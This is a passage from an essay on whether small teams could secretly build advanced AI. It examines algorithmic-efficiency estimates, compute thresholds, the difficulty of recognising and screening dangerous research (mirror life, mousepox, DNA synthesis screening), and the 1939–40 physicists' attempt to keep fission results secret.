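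The use of AI matters more here than the proof does. If machines can find what people have overlooked, a hidden algorithm will probably stay hidden for less time, and the organisations with the most machines have the best chance of finding it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Byrnes doubts that language models will find the new paradigm more or less by themselves, and says he isn't sure he would care if they did. But it would matter for a small group, which would then have to rely on a leak from a large laboratory or find the paradigm independently with weaker tools.

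### How fast algorithms have improved

Researchers compare algorithms by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better algorithm cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If an old method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a given score and a new one needs 10^21, the gain is 10.

The standard historical estimate for language models comes from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), who analysed hundreds of published models and found that algorithmic efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, on top of a ten-million-fold increase in compute. That averages about 2.5 times a year. Other estimates are somewhat higher. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists one estimate that the compute requirement halves every eight months, another of about 3 times a year based on the prices of open models, and a guess by Dario Amodei of about 4 times a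 year. About 3 times a year is a fair summary of these estimates.

A steady rate of this kind could come from a few large ideas or from hundreds of small ones. Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about which. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by reconstructing the history piece by piece.

Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and reversed one improvement at a time. After each change they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Most of the individual improvements were worth less than a factor of 2. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but testing all the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, the leading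 older design, gave only 7.9. They estimated from other people's work that the innovations they hadn't tested would add less than another factor of 10. So they could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models, compared with 22,000-fold in the historical estimate.

To look for the missing part, they trained LSTMs and Transformers with 1.6 million to almost 30 million parameters. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimated that the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the amounts of compute in use in 2017.

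The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because its error falls faster. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls as *aC*^−α for the LSTM and as *bC*^−β for the Transformer, where *C* is training compute and β is larger than α. At equal error, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's is proportional to *C*^(1−α/β), where *C* is the LSTM's compute. The exponent is positive, so the same invention saves a larger factor of compute for whoever has more of it.

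They found a second improvement that depends on scale, in how developers divide their compute between making the model bigger and training it on more text. Advice from 2020 favoured size too heavily. The corrected advice in 2022, known as "Chinchilla" scaling after the model that demonstrated it, was to increase both in step. The earlier advice had wasted little compute in small models and more in large ones.

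Extrapolated to 2023, these findings give a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. The change to the early Transformer contributes a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7, or about 1,300 together. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them by their logarithms, which attributes 88 per cent of the gain to the two changes.

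This result fits neither side of the 2008 debate well. Two ideas produced most of the progress, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to Hanson's. But those ideas fully benefited only builders with a lot of hardware, so they widened the lead of large firms over small ones. Byrnes cites the difference between the LSTM's curve and the Transformer's as evidence that a new paradigm can have a quite different relation between compute and performance. He is right, and the next change could favour small computers, although the best-documented one favoured large computers.

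The conclusion depends heavily on extrapolating from experiments on tiny models to very large ones. The study also ends in 2023, and later evidence suggests that small improvements matter more than it found. A reply to Byrnes, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists the many techniques in a recent open model, including Muon, a new optimiser that by itself roughly halves the compute needed. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses the NanoGPT speedrun as a second source of data. In the speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. Some of the gain came from faster code rather than better learning, and tricks that work on a small model may fail on a large one. Still, small models evidently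 have more room for improvement than the history up to 2023 suggested, and people without a large laboratory found much of it.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published data that seemed to show algorithms improving much faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the company's pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and the loss measures how badly it does on text it hasn't seen. OpenAI measured the loss on part of its own code.

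*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast, with a plausible range of about 4 to 10 times. Under ordinary scaling, the decline should slow, because each further multiplication of compute reduces the loss by less than the last.

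A sudden bend like this could mean that insights are arriving faster. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests instead that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and caught up on compute that it could have used earlier. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model at the bend as two years of research coming to fruition together. The earlier data also fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He also passes on doubts about the measurement, since the test set was small and OpenAI had changed how its models split text into pieces.

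In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki by publishing the loss of Anthropic's own models. By 机器之心's figures, the loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year, and then to 0.225 in an unreleased model of November 2026, or about 0.043 a year. The two companies test on different text, so their losses are not directly comparable, but Anthropic's rate of decline only about doubled while OpenAI's rose about sevenfold. That favours gw's explanation that much of the bend reflects OpenAI's particular history.

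Kaplan's reply raises two other points that matter for a small group. Loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that, among openly published models with the same loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best open models overall. A group can download such a model and improve it without paying for pretraining.

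Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases much less. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in one run, and that algorithms now matter more than the size of the run. But he adds that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because developers use so much of it on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Finding a training method may therefore take much more compute than using it.

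According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic attributes the unusually large jump in ability of its Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 to human research whose details it withholds. More training compute probably contributed too. A single company can therefore hold a secret insight worth months of progress, though Anthropic also had the hardware to exploit it.

### What sixteen chips could do

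These rates would quickly bring a small group within reach of today's models. A group with 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about the most that one proposed treaty would let people run unmonitored, could perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second at full speed. That comes to about 10^22 FLOP in a week and 10^24 in two years. Real training runs often achieve only around 40 per cent of full speed, and at that speed the group would need 40 chips to reach the same totals.

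Suppose a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of *g* each year. Training it will take only 10^24 FLOP after log(100)/log(*g*) years, which is 4.2 years if *g* is 3. Getting down to 10^22 FLOP, which the 16 chips can perform in a week, takes twice as long.

| Yearly gain | Where the rate comes from | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
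|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Gundlach and colleagues' upper limit for small models, 100-fold in 11 years | 11 | 22 |
| 2 | Ho and colleagues' total, cut tenfold to allow for possible bias | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 2.5 | Ho and colleagues' total, spread over 11 years | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| 3 | The usual round figure | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 4 | Amodei's guess in 2025 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 10 | Rumours about leading companies | 2.0 | 4.0 |

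Most of the table assumes that an algorithmic improvement gives the same gain at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important ones do not. A rate of improvement measured while a company's training runs are growing therefore overstates what a group with a fixed set of chips will gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the error with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 the next. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model, so it reports a gain of about 3×. If it had tested the new methods at the old scale, it would have found a gain of 2.5×. That correction lengthens the time in the table from 4.2 years to 5.

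Davidson concludes that the error is small for a company that measures every few months. It could be much larger for a small group, because the group stays at the same scale while the company's runs keep growing. But the 1.5 in the first row is probably too pessimistic, because it comes from models far smaller than a 10^24 run would produce. If gains after 2023 resemble those before, the answer is between 4 and 11 years.

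The scale of a group's experiments also affects which ideas it finds. Davidson imagines an improvement worth a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 in a run of 10^20. Sixteen chips can do a 10^20 run in under two hours, so the group could test many ideas at that scale. But it would see this one as a 10 per cent gain and might well discard it, while a company that can run larger tests would recognise its value.

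The starting figure of 10^26 FLOP could be too high or too low. If a frontier model now takes only 10^25 FLOP, the wait shrinks to 2.1 years, assuming efficiency triples each year. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) fears for this reason that controls on compute are close to failing. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models but perhaps not the strongest. He supposes that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods would cut this to about 10^26, still a hundred times what the 16 chips could do in two years.

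These dates mark when a small group could train something like a leading model of 2026, not a superintelligence. By then the large developers would have the same algorithms and at least a hundred times the compute. If a superintelligence would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the group would have to wait 8.4 years, and others would have had the means to build one long before. The ordinary trend therefore produces many late rivals. Only a discontinuity of the kind Byrnes describes would let a small group build a superintelligence first.

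### Observations that would tell the views apart

Byrnes believes that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm, and that they will never, for example, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. If a language model did this, it would refute his belief and weaken the case that the important discovery is still to come.

Companies could settle much of the argument about scale by publishing the measurement Davidson wants, which is how well each year's new algorithms perform with the previous year's compute. Large gains at 10^22 or 10^24 FLOP would mean small groups are keeping pace. If the gains appear only in the biggest runs, chips will remain worth monitoring.

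OpenAI's loss curve will also provide evidence. If gw is right, the steep fall should ease once the company has used up its backlog of research and its spare compute. If the fall continues for another year or two without much larger runs, better algorithms are the more likely cause. A record of how long small groups take to catch up would be more direct evidence. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, someone should match a model trained today on 10^26 FLOP with only 10^24 FLOP by early 2031. At Gundlach and colleagues' limit for small models, this would happen no earlier than late 2037.

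The clearest evidence for Byrnes's view would be a small model that learns unfamiliar skills from about as much experience as a person needs, and whose advantage over language models grows with modest increases in compute. He expects that getting from that result to a superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of work. If so, a team of thirty could do it within a year, which would leave very little time to act on the evidence.

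## Can a dangerous idea be recognised before its consequences are understood?

A government that wanted to stop a small team from building a superintelligence would do best to act before the decisive result, while few people know of the research and no industry depends on it, but it would also have the least reason to act then. David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody can foresee its harm. By the time the harm is plain, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

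Collingridge advised governments to prefer technologies they could correct cheaply after a mistake, because he did not expect better forecasting to reveal harms early enough to prevent them. The advice is reasonable for power stations, but nobody can withdraw an idea once enough people have it. The early stage may be the only one at which dangerous knowledge can be controlled, so it matters how often people have recognised the danger that early.

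### Noticed late

In 2001, Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra published an experiment with mousepox, a virus related to smallpox. They were trying to develop a contraceptive for mice, which are a serious pest in Australia. Their altered virus turned out to kill mice of a naturally resistant strain, and even some that had been vaccinated. The worry was that somebody might make a similar change to a virus that infects people.

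The project had a peaceful aim and used a virus that is harmless to humans, so a reviewer of the proposal would have had little reason for alarm. Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs nevertheless argued in a letter to the journal, *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted* (2001), that earlier work already pointed to the result. They may well have been right, but they wrote after the event, and the people best placed to connect the earlier findings had been thinking about contraception.

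The Transformer neural network attracted even less concern. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a better way to translate text. They tested it on English–German and English–French translation and on a grammar task. By their estimate, training the larger model took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100 chips running at full speed could now do in about 25 minutes. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted the paper along with more than 600 others and gave its best-paper awards to three of the others. A year later, OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model.

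The Google team expected the Transformer to be useful for images, audio and video. But its advantage over older designs grows with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues later measured, and in 2017 nobody had trained one at anything near today's scale. A reviewer who understood the whole paper and repeated every experiment would still have underestimated the Transformer.

### Mirror life

The best example of an early warning concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can take two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would build its DNA from left-handed units and its proteins from right-handed ones.

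Chemists made the first mirror-image protein in 1992, and others at Purdue University promptly remarked that a mirror organism, if it escaped, would be immune to attack by ordinary life. Synthetic biologists did not take the threat seriously at the time because such an organism seemed so remote (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists spent four days in Virginia choosing daring projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. They hoped for new drugs and for clues to the origin of life. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," said John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute. He later noted that no immunologist had been in the room. Neither the chemists making increasingly large mirror molecules nor the biologists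 building cells knew how far the other group had got.

The alarm about mirror life came from people who were looking for catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, had been compiling files on the worst biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began to fund Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who studied mirror life among other threats. In February 2022 Esvelt explained his fears over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted could find one. From late 2023, a growing group of specialists set out to prove the hypothesis wrong.

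Several of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had wanted to build them. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had shared in the 2019 grant for early work on them. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass explain that they changed their minds when they learned how much of an immune response depends on sensing chiral molecules. An infected person might be as vulnerable as someone with no working immune system. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria would have trouble digesting much natural food, but some nutrients have no handedness, and engineers could enable the bacteria to use others. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was at first unworried because the body can make antibodies against any shape. He became concerned when he considered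 the earlier steps, in which cells must detect an invader with chiral receptors.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published a warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. Most of the 38 signatories had begun as sceptics. The group judged that the capability was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments. They did not think laboratory safeguards would be enough, since anyone who had a deliberately weakened mirror bacterium could fairly easily engineer the safeguards out. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror organisms, that funders refuse such work, and that governments prevent the production of a complete mirror genome or set of proteins. They wanted no new restrictions on the mirror molecules that chemists are developing as drugs, because making these does not require a mirror organism.

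Since then UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders have ruled out funding research that leads to them. *Danger in the mirror*, an article in The Biologist, reports that the scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. *Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for countries to agree on "red lines" well before such bacteria can be made. The commitments so far are voluntary, and a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention is one of several ideas under discussion.

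### The dissent, and where to draw the line

Some scientists think the danger is overstated. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points out in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also says that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness and should still work. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" in nature. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a September 2025 workshop where attendees said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking and that experts had varying views.

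Settling the disagreement would require creating a mirror bacterium, which researchers have been asked not to do. They can instead expose immune cells to individual mirror molecules and test which antibiotics depend on handedness, and funders have begun to pay for this work. It should narrow the disagreement, though it can't show how a whole organism would fare in a forest or a lung. The dissent has less bearing on whether to ban the organism itself, since hardly anyone claims that a mirror bacterium would be worth much.

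Researchers disagree about where to stop work that could lead to a mirror cell. Adamala would draw the line at the mirror ribosome, the cell's machine for assembling proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps would then be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, sees a large gap between a mirror ribosome and a living cell, and wants to use the ribosome to make medicines. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 warning and runs a company working on mirror proteins, says regulators should never draw a line just short of the disaster, because crossing it even slightly would put the world at risk. He also says research is already eroding some of the possible lines.

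Oehm considers the mirror-life debate easier than most because the useful molecules pose little danger and the organism, which is dangerous, has little use. The danger was also unusually easy to recognise. The warning concerned a finished object whose behaviour specialists could work out, at least roughly, from existing immunology and ecology, and that object was far enough off to allow several years of discussion and drafting. Even with those advantages, 32 years passed between the remark from Purdue and a thorough analysis. With the Transformer, there was no such finished object to assess, and the mousepox result was complete before anyone outside the laboratory could worry about it.

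### What American reviewers look for

Most oversight relies on routine review. US policy defines "dual-use research of concern" as life-science research that, based on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that could be directly misapplied to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The limit to "current understanding" keeps reviewers from banning whatever they can imagine, but it also excludes any danger that nobody understands yet.

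The 2012 policy applied two tests to federally funded projects. The work had to involve one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, and it had to be one of seven types of experiment, such as making a vaccine less effective or a disease more transmissible. The mousepox experiment would have met the second test but not the first, because mousepox was not on the list. Mirror bacteria could hardly have been on it either. A policy issued in 2024 covered many more agents, but an executive order in May 2025 required officials to replace it.

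These rules have identified very few projects. In April 2012 Anthony Fauci, then head of the US institute for infectious diseases, told the Senate that officials had gone through several hundred projects and found ten that met the definition. A stricter review, which began in 2017 for experiments that might create pandemic pathogens, considered only three projects in its first five years. These low counts are poor evidence of safety because the criteria are narrow and depend heavily on scientists reporting their own work, although dangerous research may be that rare.

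### How well judges agree

Wider criteria would leave more to the reviewers' judgement, and experts on biological weapons disagree widely even about the basic risk. *Assessing the bioweapons threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) asked specialists how likely a large-scale biological attack was within ten years, and their answers ranged from 1 to 100 per cent.

Reviewers are also unreliable at the simpler task of telling which papers are good. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on a quarter of them. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among the papers the conference accepted.

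Software does better once other scientists have begun to react. Weis and Jacobson (2021), in *Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research*, trained a program to predict which biotechnology papers would end up in the top 5 per cent for influence, using signals such as the growth of the citations and collaborations around each paper. In a test on past work, it identified 19 of 20 landmark biotechnologies. This could help a funder find neglected projects, but a censor would get the warning only after the idea had started to spread. The program also measures influence, which is usually a good thing, and it would miss work that goes unnoticed for decades. Ke and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, found in a study of 22 million papers that long delays before recognition are fairly common.

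AI models could in principle judge a paper before anyone cites it. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a model to predict which of two research ideas would score better on a benchmark. It was right 77 per cent of the time. On a subset of ideas about language processing, it was right 64 per cent of the time, while human experts were right 49 per cent of the time, which is about chance.

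Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found the opposite in *TASTE*, a test of judging which of two AI safety proposals is better, where humans did better than models. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. The earlier study probably got a different result because its team could train a model on thousands of ideas whose results were known. Nobody has a comparable set of ideas labelled by how much harm they eventually did, and the few clear cases are too different from one another to learn much from. *TASTE* measures the quality of proposals rather than their danger, but a reviewer of dangerous ideas would have to make the same kind of judgement without an answer to check it against.

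### Three million papers

Even a very accurate screen would flag mostly harmless papers if dangerous ones are rare. Doctors face the same base-rate problem when they test healthy people for rare diseases. Scientists publish roughly 3 million papers a year. Suppose 10 of them are dangerous, and a screen classifies both dangerous and harmless papers correctly 99 per cent of the time. On average, it would catch 9.9 of the dangerous papers but also flag about 30,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 3,000 would identify a dangerous paper.

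If *N* papers include *D* dangerous ones and a screen classifies each paper correctly with probability *a*, it will flag *aD* + (1 − *a*)(*N* − *D*) papers on average. The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false alarms. When *D* is tiny, false alarms far outnumber correct flags. The table shows results for different assumptions.

| Papers screened | Dangerous papers | Accuracy | Flags | Share of flags that are real |
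|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 10 | 99% | 30,010 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 3 million | 10 | 99.9% | 3,010 | 1 in 300 |
| 3 million | 10 | 99.99% | 310 | 1 in 31 |
| 30,000 (one field) | 10 | 99% | 310 | 1 in 31 |
| 30,000 (one field) | 5 | 99% | 305 | 1 in 62 |
| 30 million (AI writes most) | 10 | 99% | 300,010 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 30 million (AI writes most) | 100 | 99% | 300,100 | 1 in 3,000 |

If a screen checked three million papers a year and ten were dangerous, it could wrongly flag only one harmless paper in 300,000 for half its flags to be correct. At the 77 per cent accuracy that *TASTE* estimates for humans, it would flag about 690,000 papers a year and still miss two or three of the ten dangerous ones.

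Screening only one hundredth of all papers helps as much as making the screen a hundred times more accurate, provided that all the dangerous papers are in that hundredth. If half of them are elsewhere, that half is never screened. In 2017, a search confined to papers on artificial general intelligence would have missed "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the architecture later used in large language models but tested it mainly on translation.

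About 140 specialists could review 30,000 flags a year if each flag took one specialist a day, and any large government could afford that. A second check that was also right 99 per cent of the time would cut the false alarms to 300, and a third would cut them to three. But the extra checks would reduce false alarms this much only if their mistakes were independent. The 30 or so people at the 2019 workshop would each have passed mirror bacteria as safe, because they all lacked the same piece of immunology. Several copies of one AI model would similarly share blind spots.

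Research written by AI makes screening harder. If the number of papers rises tenfold but the number of dangerous ones stays the same, there are ten times as many false alarms for the same few real cases. If dangerous papers also increase tenfold, the share of flags that are correct stays the same, but specialists have ten times as much work. AI reviewers could do the reading, though the amount left for people would depend on their error rate. An author with a copy of the screening model could also have another model reword a paper until it passed. A laboratory where AI systems test ideas and pass the results to one another may have no reason to write a paper.

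### The watcher's dilemma

Reviewers would make fewer mistakes if they had a list of dangerous ideas to look for, but the list would itself be an information hazard. It would be more dangerous than the scattered papers it came from, because an expert would already have picked out the ideas that work. Szilard has a similar problem in Bostrom's story, where he cannot explain the danger without spreading it, and a screening agency would face that problem every day.

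Giving the list to 140 specialists would be risky even if each had only a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, since the chance of at least one leak would be about 76 per cent. The agency could give each specialist a single item, so that no one person could leak the whole list. That would protect the list but weaken the screening, because specialists may need to combine their knowledge to recognise a danger. The danger of mirror life became clear only when chemists, cell builders and immunologists compared what they knew, and an agency that kept them apart would have recreated the conditions of the 2019 workshop.

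Broad categories reveal less than specific entries. The seven types of experiment in the American policy give a would-be attacker little information beyond what is in a textbook. Because they are so broad, they also give a reviewer little help with a new case.

The scientists who warned about mirror life chose to publish, accepting a real attention hazard. The geneticist George Church, one of the signatories, has said that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from the published research, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. But the organism was still years of expensive work away, and its most likely makers were well-meaning scientists who would stop if they knew the risk. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that secrecy would be "infeasible and destabilizing", because the materials and skills are spread around the world and rivals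 might suspect a weapons programme. This case for publishing does not apply to an idea that one person could use the same afternoon, because the warning would reach the few who wanted to do harm at the same time as everyone else, leaving no time to organise against them.

### Screening without showing the list

Companies that make DNA to order face a version of this problem, and cryptographers have found a good solution to it. A company should refuse to make the genes of dangerous pathogens for customers with no legitimate need. But if the list of forbidden sequences includes hazards that are not widely known, keeping a copy on every company's computers would invite theft. Customers also do not want to disclose sequences that may be trade secrets.

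*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free service that keeps both sides' information private. Software cuts an order into short overlapping fragments and compares each, in disguised form, with the list of hazardous sequences.

1. The keepers of the list convert each dangerous fragment *h* into a number *H*(*h*) and raise that to a secret power *k*. They store only the results, *H*(*h*)^*k*, from which nobody can feasibly work back to *h* without the key.
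2. The DNA company converts a fragment *x* of the order in the same way, but raises it to a random power *r* of its own, and sends off *H*(*x*)^*r*. The random power hides the fragment.
3. The key-holders raise what they receive to the power *k* and return *H*(*x*)^(*rk*), without having learned what *x* is.
4. The company removes its own *r*, which leaves *H*(*x*)^*k*, and sends this to be compared with the stored results. A match means that the fragment is on the list.

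If the conversion didn't use a secret key, a thief could run every known gene through it and see which ones matched. SecureDNA divides the key among several servers, so breaking into one is not enough to get the key. Somebody could still test guesses by submitting orders, which is a reason to limit how many each customer can submit.

The scheme works because DNA has a four-letter alphabet and a fragment is either on the list or not. Changing one letter of a fragment completely changes the number computed from it, so the keepers of the list have to work out in advance which variants would also be dangerous and add each one. Two physicists can describe the same chain reaction without a single sentence in common, so a program that screened ideas would have to compare meanings instead of letters and accept loose matches. Loose matching would reveal more about the list than exact matching does,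 because someone could submit many slightly different drafts, see which ones were flagged, and infer the forbidden idea.

Someone has to know that a sequence is dangerous before it can be added to a list of hazards. In 2000, no such list, however well encrypted, would have contained the altered mousepox virus. Screening by sequence would miss mirror DNA for a different reason, because it can have the same sequence of letters as ordinary DNA. Suppliers would have to control it by its handedness and length, as they would any other suspicious material, and biologists have proposed limits on how much of a mirror genome a company may sell. Those limits don't need to be secret, because the people who recognised the danger have already made it public.

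## Have physicists and biologists managed to keep dangerous results secret?

The scientists who recognised the danger of mirror life chose to publicise it. In 1939, some of the physicists who recognised the danger of nuclear fission tried to keep their results secret, and in 2011 an American advisory board tried to keep parts of two papers on bird flu secret. Both attempts left detailed records, so we can examine who wanted secrecy in each case, how long it lasted, who else found the result, and what the delay achieved.

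### Szilard's campaign

Szilard began looking for a way to keep the chain reaction secret years before anyone knew of a nuclear reaction that could sustain one. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share their results only with one another. The leading British physicists responded coolly, according to the historian Spencer Weart in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). They thought the chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the means Szilard then had in mind, and they found secrecy alien to science. They also suspected that he wanted money, because he had taken out a patent.

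In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that physicists in Europe had split the uranium nucleus. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough neutrons to cause another. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, since it would probably never happen, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

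On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might soon cable a proposal to withhold results. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later but did not mention secrecy, and no cable came for weeks. In March, Joliot's team reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi's and Szilard's groups had found this independently, but they asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold their papers.

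Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled a full plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt showed who had been first, but the journals would hold them until it was safe to publish. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Szilard's circle quickly won the support of two prominent British physicists, a group in Washington also studying fission, and Niels Bohr, though he had doubts.

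Joliot refused. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official history, attributes this to a single letter that had already appeared in print, but Joliot's colleagues later remembered several reasons. He believed in open exchange between scientists of all countries, and he thought a bomb was many years away. He needed credit for his discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that came, as far as he knew, from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had announced the discovery in February, so the secret seemed to be out.

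On 22 April *Nature* printed an estimate by Joliot's team that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true number is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. German physicists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and George Thomson decided to warn the British government. Joliot's refusal to join the secrecy pact had been enough to defeat it, as Bostrom's "unilateralist's curse" predicts. His agreement might not have gained much time, though, because Georgy Flerov and Lev Rusinov in Leningrad, whom nobody had invited to join the pact, had made their own measurement by April.

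### The American journals fall silent

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in neutral America carried on. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to do something about secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists, whose careers would suffer if they didn't publish. The committee did nothing, and in April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings proposed that the physicists censor themselves.

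Szilard had already withheld a paper of his own on reactors. When he asked Fermi to hold back a measurement of how many neutrons graphite absorbs, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, took Szilard's side. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which turned out to be the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication.

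Then the *Physical Review* of 15 June published a report from Berkeley on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson had discovered it without seeing any connection with fission research. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had begun asking journal editors to send him any paper that touched on fission. His committee sent each paper to a few specialists, released the harmless ones and held the rest. The held papers were to keep their original dates when they were published. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled everything that American journals published on fission, without any legal authority.

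The silence lasted until after the war. The *Physical Review* received the paper on the discovery of plutonium in January 1941 but did not print it until 1946. But others had Turner's idea almost at once. In July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the German army that a reactor could make a new explosive element from ordinary uranium, and Egon Bretscher and Norman Feather reached a similar conclusion in Cambridge that year. Germany could not use the idea because it never had a working reactor.

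### What the graphite secret was worth

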